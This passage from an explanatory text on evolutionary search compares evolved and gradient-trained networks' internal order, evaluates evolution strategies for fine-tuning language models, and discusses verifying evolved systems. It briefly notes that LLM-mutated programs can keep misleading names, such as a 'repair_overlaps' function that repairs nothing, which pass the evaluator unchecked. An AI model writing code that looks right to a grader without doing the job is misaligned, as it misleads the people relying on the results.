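The evolved skull network from Picbreeder was far more orderly inside than its gradient-trained counterparts. Gradient descent could not reproduce the skull image with the evolved network's irregular wiring, so Kumar and colleagues first converted the evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to match the colour of every pixel.

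Pictures of the evolved network's neuron activity show left-right symmetry from the early layers to the output. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes and mouth. The network contains only 24 different patterns. The trained network has many more, most of them irregular patches, and left-right symmetry appears only in its final layer.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because features that should vary independently change together. The opposite, a unified factored representation, encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

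They tested this with weight sweeps, which change one weight in small steps while holding the others fixed, and redraw the picture each time. A sweep can reveal differences between networks that give the same output for every input. For example, one network might compute |x| as k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1, and another as p × max(0, x) + q × max(0, −x), with p = q = 1. Lowering k to 0.8 flattens both arms of the graph equally, but lowering p to 0.8 flattens only the right arm and destroys the symmetry.

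In the evolved skull network, sweeping one weight opens the mouth and sweeping another makes the skull wink. The published sweeps of the trained network only distort the image. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and they released the full set so that others can check. They also considered whether the trained network might be orderly in a way that single neurons don't show, with each feature spread over a combination of neurons. They looked at the main combinations and swept the weights in random directions, but the trained network still looked disordered.

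Evolved networks don't have to be disorderly inside. Picbreeder's users selected only on behaviour, because they saw pictures and not networks. But they saw 15 offspring at a time, and a network whose mutations produced varied but recognisable pictures gave them more to choose from, so their choices could indirectly favour an orderly internal structure. The sequence in which features appeared probably helped as well. In the ancestry of Picbreeder's skull image, symmetry appeared long before the skull did, and later mutations built on it.

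### What the skull comparison leaves open

The comparison covers only three pictures in detail: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. The search method is also only one of several differences between the networks. The trained networks had a fixed target, while Picbreeder's users did not. The trained networks also had ordinary, fully connected layers, so they could use many links that the evolved networks lacked.

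An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley separates some of these differences. Kumar and colleagues report that it used NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, with finished Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and links than the originals. Extra size is only weak evidence of fracture, but it supports the view that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. A better test would evolve some networks and train others by gradient descent, using the same wiring and target picture, then compare their neurons directly.

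Another open question is whether human taste is necessary. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* replicates Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the users, so its networks could help to answer this. But the replication aimed to recreate the conditions of the original experiment and did not try to match the quality of the original networks' internals.

### Whether internal order makes a difference

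In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) found that the two skull networks behave differently once training continues, so their internal order can matter even to people who never look inside. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. In one experiment, they trained each network only on the pixels around the mouth, first to open the mouth in small steps and then to close it. After each of 30 cycles, they measured how much the rest of the skull had changed.

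The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the gradient-trained one gradually corrupted it. The evolved networks also forgot less in three similar tasks, two with the butterfly and one with the apple, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched for the best depth, size and training settings for the gradient-trained networks. All the networks forgot a lot when the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, so the evolved network's organisation helped only with changes that suited it.

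The open-mouth target came from a weight sweep of the evolved network, which might have unfairly favoured that network. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to draw a different open mouth and a smaller nose, and the evolved network still forgot less. They acknowledge that some other generated targets worked less well. They also added spare neurons to the evolved networks, with connections initially too weak to change the pictures. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot, so the advantage seems to depend partly on having little unused capacity.

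These results matter for opacity because a useful explanation should let us predict what happens when a part changes. The explanation "these weights control the mouth" is much less useful if changing those weights also changes the forehead.

### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Two more studies from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can also produce some of this order. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave it mostly new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, the neurons became partly orderly, and many were symmetrical. Some of the order in Picbreeder's networks therefore seems to come from the wiring, whatever method sets the weights.

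Do and colleagues also looked for good wiring without an evolved network to copy. Their method trains an ordinary network, finds pairs of neurons in the same layer with almost the same activity, removes one of each pair and retrains the rest. In one example, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left simpler, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so the result depends on which weights remain, not only on how many. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and adding or removing layers made the networks less orderly.

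They measured order by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass. The measure is rough because a weight with no visible effect also passes.

Do and colleagues support their results with a calculation that bears directly on whether readable mechanisms are rare. Take a task that consists of P simple parts, and a network with L layers of W neurons. Among all the weight settings that solve the task, they give an upper limit on the share with suitably sparse wiring:

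W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L − 1))).

With four parts and three layers, the formula limits the share of orderly solutions to about 1 in 20,000 for layers of 10 neurons and 1 in 220,000 for layers of 20, so wider networks would contain a smaller share. But the theory also claims that the share approaches 1 at an ideal size, which would leave gradient descent with nothing else to find. Its own formula contradicts this. For four parts with two inputs each, the ideal size is three layers of 8 neurons, where the formula allows a share of at most about 1 in 10,000. The experiments are more convincing than this explanation of them. Lehman and Stanley also describe orderly solutions as rare but do not count them, so this step of the argument from selection remains plausible but unproven.

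Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, left the wiring alone and changed what training rewards. They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. In one version, it compresses the 65,536 values of a neuron's activity picture into two numbers, then tries to rebuild the picture from those numbers and a label for the neuron's layer and type. Regular pictures are easier to rebuild than irregular ones. The main network minimises

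task error + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets how much regularity counts. Training raises λ gradually from zero, because too much pressure at the start could stop the main network from learning the task. The second network could weaken this pressure by learning to rebuild irregular pictures too. To prevent this, it learns only from the quarter of the pixels that it already rebuilds best.

With this addition, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed more symmetrical and regular neurons. Sheppard and colleagues judged this by eye, on a single image, and the result varied with the random starting weights. The networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse. In the version described above, many neurons repeated the same regular patterns. Kumar and colleagues count such repetition as part of fracture, so the network was more regular but not fully unified.

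In the second experiment, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. On such tasks, networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median network took 98,000 steps to solve 99 per cent of the problems it had not trained on. Adding the best version of the organizer reduced this to 8,000 steps.

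In another version, a trained organizer took 13,000 steps to generalise, while one with fixed random weights took 33,000. So part of the benefit came from forcing the activity through a narrow bottleneck. Faster generalisation does not by itself make a network readable, although earlier research found that networks which grok such tasks have highly regular internals. Together, the two studies suggest that disorder is not an unavoidable result of gradient descent, at least in small networks.

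### Evolved formulas and rules

Evolved formulas and short programs are much easier to read than most networks. Researchers found the symmetry in FunSearch's evolved function by reading it. Reading the formula for Kepler's planets also exposes the misplaced hyperbolic tangent, which the formula's near-perfect score did not reveal.

Evolutionary search can also produce lists of if-then rules. Suppose it evolved the following rules for a fan:

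1. If the room is above 26 °C, turn the fan on.
2. Otherwise, if a window is open, turn it off.
3. Otherwise, if the humidity is above 70 per cent, turn it on.
4. Otherwise, turn it off.

Anyone can predict what this list will do. If the fan comes on in a cool, humid room, rule 3 is the reason, and the reader only has to check that the first two rules did not apply. In a list of 200 rules, explaining why the last one applied means checking that the other 199 did not. The number of possible situations grows even faster. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A person could therefore understand every rule and still be unable to predict what the whole list will do.

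Bloat makes evolved programs harder to understand by adding code that does nothing, though simplification can often remove it. Programs that a language model has mutated have the advantage of meaningful names and comments, but these can mislead a reader because the evaluator runs the code without checking whether they are accurate. A function called "repair_overlaps" can survive for many generations without repairing anything.

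A short formula is readable because the designer chose to search among formulas, not because of the selection process. Some symbolic regression methods use gradient-trained transformers to write formulas, and a ten-symbol formula is just as easy to read whether a transformer or a genetic algorithm produced it.

### What researchers can read in language models

Nobody can read a language model's weights the way they would read a formula. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so labelling them one by one explains little. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, and then try to work out what each feature stands for. The organizer of Sheppard and colleagues is also an autoencoder, but it changes the main network during training, while a sparse autoencoder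 usually describes a finished model.

Such work has found some order. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies in which a language model's activity for counting, days of the week or colours forms simple geometric shapes. Researchers can explain part of the model's behaviour by where its activity lies on the shape. Sheppard and colleagues also cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*, which suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

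In other findings, the mechanism looks more like a long list of special rules. Kumar and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity tracked the state of the board using many local rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were already occupied. A person can read that rule easily, like any single rule in a list of 200. Kumar and colleagues also cite an analysis of how Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation used a rough estimate that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92.

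We cannot tell from behaviour alone how common fractured internals are. Sheppard and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They read this as a sign of fractured internals, which it may be. But a model could also pass such a test and still be disorganised internally, as the gradient-trained skull network was. Sheppard and colleagues also warn against assuming that a network is badly organised because we cannot interpret it, since our tools may be inadequate.

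An evolved formula is therefore far more readable than a gradient-trained language model, but the two differ in form and by many orders of magnitude in size. Evolution strategies can now fine-tune language models too, which allows a closer comparison. A model tuned this way has the same architecture and starts from the same gradient-trained weights as one fine-tuned by backpropagation, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier to read.

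## Scale: evaluations, dimensions and large models

The scale of an evolutionary search can mean the number of dimensions it searches, the number of candidates it evaluates, or the size of the finished system. A single run can be very large by one of these measures and small by another.

| Search | What it changes | Candidates evaluated | Finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone detector | 1,800 bits | about 250,000 | 100 cells of a chip |
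| AutoML-Zero's largest runs | a short program | roughly 9 to 43 trillion | a short program |
| Zhang and colleagues' digit classifier | 3.3 million weights | 20 million | 3.3 million weights |
| Qiu and colleagues' largest Qwen model | about 7 billion weights | 15,000 | about 7 billion weights |

The language model in the last row has about 2,000 times as many weights as the digit classifier, but surprisingly, ES tuned it with less than a thousandth as many candidates.

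### Why billions of dimensions should be too many

The classical argument against evolution at this scale starts with the easiest possible objective, a score that rises in a straight line. Choose the axes so that the true gradient points along the first axis and has length 1. The score of a perturbation εᵢ then depends only on its first coordinate, zᵢ. The ES estimate of the gradient is therefore proportional to

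(1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ.

The first coordinate of this estimate is the average of zᵢ², or about 1. Every other coordinate averages products of two independent random numbers, so its expected value is zero and its variance is 1/N. With d dimensions, the squared length of the estimate is about 1 + d/N, and the cosine of its angle with the true gradient is roughly

√(N/(N + d)).

With 30 perturbations and 7 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.00007, so the random part of the update is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Matching the digit classifier's 3.9 per cent correlation would take about 11 million perturbations per update.

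Because real scores curve, the search can't make up for a poor direction by taking longer steps, as it could if the score were linear. If the score curves downwards equally in every direction, the best step along an ES estimate from N perturbations of d weights gains only N/(N + d) as much as the best step along the true gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights, ES with 30 perturbations would need about 230 million updates, or 7 billion evaluations, to gain as much as a single gradient step. A larger population reduces the number of updates but hardly changes the total number of evaluations, which is about one per weight.

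Qiu and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in which the amount of exploration needed when changing parameters grows with the square of their number. When varying actions, as most reinforcement learning does, it grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode's length. Doubling the size of a model would therefore quadruple the exploration ES needs, while doubling the length of its answers would multiply the exploration reinforcement learning needs by sixteen. So even in theory, ES has some advantage on tasks with long answers and a single reward at the end.

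### The Countdown experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on such a task, Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

In each iteration, they created 30 perturbed copies of the model with σ = 0.001. Each copy attempted training problems, always choosing its most probable next token. They rescaled the 30 rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then made an ordinary ES update. They deliberately left out common refinements such as mirrored pairs and ranking. To save memory, they perturbed the weights in place, one layer at a time, and later regenerated the same noise from its random seed to subtract it.

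Training used 200 problems and ran for 500 iterations, and accuracy was measured on a separate set of 2,000 problems. ES used the same settings for every model. The reinforcement-learning baselines, PPO and variants of GRPO, used the same total number of sample evaluations as ES. For the original baselines, a small search was also run to find good settings for each model. The February 2026 version of the paper includes two stronger baselines built with VERL, a widely used reinforcement-learning library. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

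| Model | Before tuning | Best original baseline | Best VERL baseline | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

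ES did best on all seven models, and the gains over the untuned models are far too large to be due to chance. These results refute the claim that ES can't tune billions of weights with a small population. The size of its lead over reinforcement learning is much less certain. With the VERL baselines, its lead fell from 28 points to about 17 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from about 14 points to 1 on the smallest model.

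On tasks other than Countdown, ES did about as well as reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 53 per cent to between 77 and 81 per cent. Three published models trained by reinforcement learning scored between 78 and 81 per cent, although one of them was trained on different data. ES also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent, but Qiu and colleagues report no reinforcement-learning result for comparison.

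### Doubts about the baselines

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown comparison on two small models, using Qiu and colleagues' ES code and the VERL version of GRPO. GRPO performed better than ES on both models.

| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO with VERL, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO with VERL, Abdi and colleagues |
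|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 27.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The Llama results are more informative, because the two groups got almost the same accuracy from ES, but Abdi and colleagues got two and a half times the accuracy from GRPO. This suggests that Qiu and colleagues had a weak baseline, at least for that model. They report fixed default settings for the VERL baselines, with 8 answers per problem, while Abdi and colleagues matched the number of answers to the number used for ES. The absolute scores are not strictly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point in training.

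Abdi and colleagues also compared the methods on three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, and ES scored higher in the other, by 1.4 points. They conclude that ES comes within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, which is about right for mathematics but not for Countdown, where the gap for Llama was 22 points.

On this evidence, ES and GRPO raise accuracy on reasoning tasks about equally well, and which does better depends on the implementation. This is still surprising, because ES would be expected to need billions of evaluations.

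### Why thirty perturbations might be enough

One explanation, already suggested for the digit classifier, is that only a few directions matter. If the score curves in only k of the d directions and is flat in the rest, noise in the flat directions does not affect it, and the best ES step gains N/(N + k) times as much as an ideal gradient step. With k = 1,000 and N = 30, this fraction is about 3 per cent, so 500 updates would gain about as much as 15 ideal gradient steps. With k = 1 million, 500 updates would gain less than a fiftieth of one step.

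For this explanation to work, k probably has to be in the thousands or lower. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it may be, citing earlier evidence that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that adjusting a small number of well-spread combinations of weights works nearly as well as adjusting every weight. But they did not measure k for Countdown.

A second possibility is that good solutions lie densely around the pretrained weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) cites *Neural thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), whose subtitle states that "diverse task experts are dense around pretrained weights". If one perturbation in ten made a model clearly better at a task, a population of 30 would include at least one such model 96 per cent of the time. If only one in 1,000 did, this would fall to 3 per cent. Measuring how often random perturbations help, and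 by how much, would test this possibility directly.

Both explanations depend on pretraining, which has already given the model most of the abilities it needs. Hayes and colleagues found evidence for this on MATH500, where ES tuning produced correct answers to only 6 problems that the original model had never solved in many attempts. Most of the gain in accuracy must therefore have come from more reliably solving problems that the original model could already solve some of the time.

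Qiu and colleagues themselves hypothesise that ES helps by smoothing the reward, which has many abrupt steps because changing one token can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The perturbations are large enough to reach well beyond the local slope, with a length of about 84 for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 3.6 in the digit experiment. But smoothing alone doesn't solve the dimension problem, because the search still has to estimate the slope of the smoothed reward from 30 samples. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the hypothesis, and Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, still lists a theory of why ES scales among its research directions.

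### Searching a small space around a large model

If few directions matter, a designer can also choose them in advance and search only those. This was the usual approach before ES worked on all the weights. Qiu and colleagues mention one study that used CMA-ES to tune the 325 weights in the last layer of a transformer, and another that tuned up to 1,600 numbers in low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weight matrices. For 325 weights, the CMA-ES covariance matrix has about 53,000 distinct entries, which is easy to store.

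Evolutionary model merging goes further and leaves the individual weights alone. It starts with several models that people have already fine-tuned from the same base model, and searches for the best recipe for combining them. In a simple version, each merged weight is

base + w₁ × (model 1 − base) + w₂ × (model 2 − base).

Suppose a weight is 0.2 in the base model, 0.5 in a model tuned for mathematics and 0.1 in one tuned for Japanese. With w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.5, the merged weight is 0.2 + 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.33. The whole model can share one pair of coefficients, or each layer can have its own. With a pair for each of 32 layers, the genotype would have 64 numbers, however many weights the model has. For 30 perturbations in 64 dimensions, the formula for the cosine gives about 0.56, so the number of dimensions is not an obstacle here.

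Qiu and colleagues cite *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2025) as an example of this approach. The finished system can be huge, but evolution has set only a few dozen numbers in it. The search can produce only combinations of the models it started with, and gradient descent did nearly all the learning.

### Forgetting after ES tuning

Searching all the weights can make a model worse at tasks other than the one it is trained on, which a test on the training task doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. With ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value.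 HellaSwag accuracy stayed level when the model was trained with GRPO.

After 500 iterations, the ES model was about 1,000 times as far from the original weights as the GRPO model. ES had moved nearly all of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95 per cent of them practically unchanged, each moving by less than a millionth.

Much of this movement is probably noise. Because ES rescales the rewards to a standard deviation of 1, every update has about the same size, even if the rewards contain no useful information. With the Countdown settings of Qiu and colleagues, each weight moves by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009, per update, which is about 90 times the threshold for counting a weight as changed. Over 500 updates, random movements of this size add up to about 0.002 per weight, twice the size of the perturbations.

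This also limits the argument that noise in flat directions does no harm, because a direction that is flat for Countdown can still matter for HellaSwag. The calculation suggests some remedies, such as stopping when performance on the target task stops improving, taking smaller steps or using more perturbations. A hundred times as many perturbations would reduce the drift to a tenth.

Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting on only one model and one earlier ability, and their GRPO runs may have benefited from a penalty for moving away from the original model. Unlike them, Park and colleagues found less forgetting with ES. In their experiment with invented facts, ES preserved the facts while PPO and GRPO erased nearly all of them. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schweighofer and colleagues, from the same laboratory, in which ES changed the model's output probabilities on the training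 task less than reinforcement learning did. This is consistent with the large drift in the weights, since many weight changes have little effect on the output. Whether ES causes more forgetting than GRPO seems to depend on the settings and the ability tested.

### Accuracy and solution coverage

A tuned model can also lose solutions to the kind of problem it trained on. Accuracy with a single answer, called pass@1, doesn't reveal this. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a problem n times and gets it right c times, the estimate is

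1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20 per cent and pass@5 is about 78 per cent.

A model with a high pass@1 can still have poor coverage. A model that always solves 80 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 80 per cent for every k. A second model that solves each problem 60 per cent of the time has a lower pass@1, but its pass@5 is about 99 per cent. The second model is more useful where a program can check the answers, as in a search for proofs or working code.

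Hayes and colleagues compared ES with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and up to 128 answers per problem (k). On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the two methods usually performed about equally at k = 2, and ES did better at higher k. As k increased, some models tuned with reinforcement learning did worse than their untuned originals, as earlier research had also found, but no model tuned with ES did.

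The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model changed. A problem counts as gained if only the tuned model solved it, and as lost if only the original model did. The comparison model is OatZero, a published model trained with a variant of GRPO.

| Problem set | Gained, ES | Lost, ES | Gained, OatZero | Lost, OatZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
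| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Over the three sets, ES gained 84 problems and lost 24, while OatZero gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, OatZero gave almost the same wrong answer every time. Wrong answers varied more with ES, so another attempt has a better chance of succeeding. ES also did better when the final answer was chosen by a vote among the model's answers, so its advantage does not depend on a program to check them.

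Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging over perturbed models. The Countdown runs also chose only the most probable tokens in training, which may contribute because the reward then doesn't depend directly on the model's confidence. GRPO explicitly makes successful answers more probable, which can leave little probability for the alternatives.

The results are consistent across many models, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also reports broader coverage than GRPO. But other groups had trained the larger models, using their own recipes to raise accuracy. Hayes and colleagues mention but did not test reinforcement-learning methods designed to preserve variety, including one that improves pass@k while lowering pass@1 somewhat. Their study also comes from the laboratory that produced the original Countdown results, and it covers only mathematics.

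### How EGGROLL makes large populations cheap

A population of 30 may be enough for fine-tuning, but a noisier or harder task needs a larger one. Ordinary ES becomes slow with large populations because each candidate has its own version of every weight matrix. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can load a matrix once and use it for many inputs, but with a different matrix for each candidate, it spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory.

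Sarkar and colleagues solved this with a method called EGGROLL. Instead of drawing a full matrix of noise, it draws two narrow matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns. The perturbation is

E = (1/√r) ABᵀ.

The perturbation has rank r, and a rank of 1 was enough in the experiments. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, ordinary noise has about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have 8,192 at rank 1.

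The GPU never has to build E. Suppose A = (1, 2), B = (3, −1) and the input is u = (1, 1). E has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), and applying it to u gives (2, 4). EGGROLL gets the same result by taking the dot product of B and u, which is 3 − 1 = 2, and then multiplying A by 2. The output of the perturbed layer is the ordinary output plus σ times this result. All candidates share the original weight matrix, so the GPU can process them together. For a billion-parameter model and a large population, this made training about 100 times as fast as with ordinary ES, and up to 91 per cent as fast as simply running the model.

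Every row of a rank-1 perturbation E is a multiple of the same vector, but the update adds up many different perturbations, so with at least 4,096 of them it can change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the error from using low-rank noise shrinks in proportion to 1/r, and that, if σ is small enough, even the rank-1 update approaches the ordinary ES update as the number of parameters grows. On 16 control tasks and games, EGGROLL matched ordinary ES on seven, beat it on seven and did worse on two.

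They then fine-tuned RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35 per cent accuracy with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO, in the same time on the same GPU. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64. Using a recurrent model helped because its state has a fixed size, which leaves more memory for the population than a transformer, which stores information about every earlier token. With Qwen transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally.

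Lower memory use also let EGGROLL tune a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model on hardware where GRPO did not fit. GRPO used the Adam optimiser, so it had to store each weight, its gradient and two running averages, whereas ES needs to store little more than the weight. After 12 hours of tuning with EGGROLL on 32 GPUs, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition had risen from 13 to 30 per cent, or about five more correct answers out of 30.

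### Training a language model from scratch

All the models with billions of parameters in these experiments had already learned language by backpropagation. Starting from random weights is much harder, as results from Sarkar and colleagues show. They trained a small recurrent model, with six layers of 256 units, to predict text one character at a time. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, which is as uncertain as a choice among about 10.6 equally likely characters. The backpropagation-trained transformer reached 3.58 bits, or about 12 characters.

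This is a success for ES because training remained stable despite the model's 8-bit arithmetic. But the transformer was a weak baseline, because it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas language-model developers normally use Adam or a similar optimiser. It also differed in architecture and arithmetic. Both models saw the same small batches of 16 text sequences, but the largest ES run, with 1,048,576 perturbations, used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Sarkar and colleagues present this as a way to use extra computation when data is scarce. ES did far worse with a population of 2, whereas fine-tuning succeeded with 30 perturbations.

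The kind of feedback helps to explain the contrast. In pretraining, every token has a known correct answer, and backpropagation uses the errors on all of them, while ES uses only one score per perturbation. As a rough rule, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a backpropagation step takes about as much as three forward passes. Thirty perturbations therefore take about ten times as much computation as a backpropagation step and yield a far worse direction.

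On a task like Countdown, backpropagation loses much of this advantage. The only feedback is whether the final answer is right, so GRPO also gets one score per answer and has to generate many answers to learn. ES with 30 perturbed models generates as many answers as GRPO with groups of 30, but needs no backward pass.

None of these studies shows an evolutionary method training a competitive large language model from random weights, or beating a well-tuned transformer at pretraining with the same computation. In these studies, the largest model fine-tuned with ES had 32 billion parameters, and the only language model trained from scratch with ES was the six-layer network.

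## Verification: what can be shown about an evolved system

People who want to rely on an evolved system can check a single output, test the system on a sample of inputs, or prove that it has some property on every input in a range. Checking one list that a program has sorted shows whether that list is correct, but the program may still fail on the next one. A thousand passed tests make frequent failures unlikely, but only a proof covers the untested inputs in the range.

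### Outputs that anyone can check

Some searches need only one good output. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that fill a grid with zeros and ones. The grid should contain as many ones as possible, but no three rows and three columns may have ones at all nine of their crossings. The maximum number of ones is called a Zarankiewicz number. For a 3 × 3 grid it is 8, because only the full grid breaks the rule.

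For 11 rows and 21 columns, the search found a grid with 116 ones. There are 165 ways to choose three rows and 1,330 ways to choose three columns, so a computer can quickly check all 219,450 combinations. This check proves that the maximum is at least 116, without requiring anyone to trust the language model or the evolved program. Two of the seven programs that Bhan and colleagues publish do little more than print a finished grid. That would be a serious fault in a program meant for other inputs, but it doesn't affect the proof, and neither does the number of candidates that failed during the search.

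However, this grid proves only that the maximum is at least 116. Showing that it is exactly 116 also requires a proof that none of the 2²³¹ possible grids does better. Other mathematicians had already proved upper bounds, and the search reached them in three open cases: 116 ones for this grid, 121 for 11 × 22 and 132 for 12 × 22. In 41 other open cases, its grids fell short of the upper bound, so the maximum remains unknown. The search also missed the known maximum in three of the seven settled cases that Bhan and colleagues tried, so better grids may well exist in some of the open ones.

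Guo and colleagues report both kinds of claim. One result is a finite object, a nine-element counterexample to a proposed mathematical rule. Another is an inequality about hypercubes of every dimension, which no number of examples could prove. They checked both with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

### What passed tests show

Most evolved systems must also handle inputs that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n test inputs independently from the same source. The system passes all of them with probability

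(1 − p)ⁿ.

This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees n passes and no failures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 500 tests the bound is 0.6 per cent. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures.

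The calculation assumes that the tester chose the system before seeing the results, but evolutionary search uses the results to choose it. A candidate that fails 1 per cent of the time passes 500 tests with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. Among 1,000 such independent candidates, between six and seven will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99.9 per cent. Someone who sees only the survivor and applies the usual bound will conclude that it fails less than 0.6 per cent of the time, when it actually fails 1 per cent of the time.

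Related candidates share faults, so evolved candidates have fewer independent chances to pass the tests by luck than the same number of unrelated candidates would. But the search also uses earlier test results to choose what to try next, so it can fit the tests more closely than luck alone would allow.

### Fresh tests and a correction for the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to finish the search, then test the winning candidate, unchanged, on inputs that were not used in choosing it. The 3/n bound then applies again, however many candidates the search tried. Guo and colleagues did this with their 32 unused inputs, but even passing all 32 would only bound a program's failure rate at about 9 per cent.

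If the winner fails the fresh tests and the designer returns to the search for another candidate, those tests have become part of selection and are no longer fresh.

When new tests are too expensive, the designer can correct for the number of candidates instead. If M candidates existed before testing began, the chance that any candidate with a failure rate above p passes all n tests is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a bound of about

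(3 + ln M)/n.

| Candidates | Bound after 500 passed tests | Passed tests needed for a bound of 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 1,650 |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 2,800 |
| 1 trillion | 6.1% | 5,100 |

The correction grows slowly, but this version is too small for evolution, where later candidates depend on how earlier ones did in the same tests. A safe correction has to count every genotype that the search could have produced. For the 62,208 formulas that fit the majority circuit's pattern, the bound is then about 14/n. For Thompson's strings of 1,800 bits it is about 1,250/n, so a bound of 1 per cent would take 125,000 passed tests, compared with 300 if the tests had not been used in the search.

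Neither remedy helps if the evaluator accepts wrong answers, or if the inputs in normal use differ from those in the tests.

### Machines that an experiment cannot tell apart

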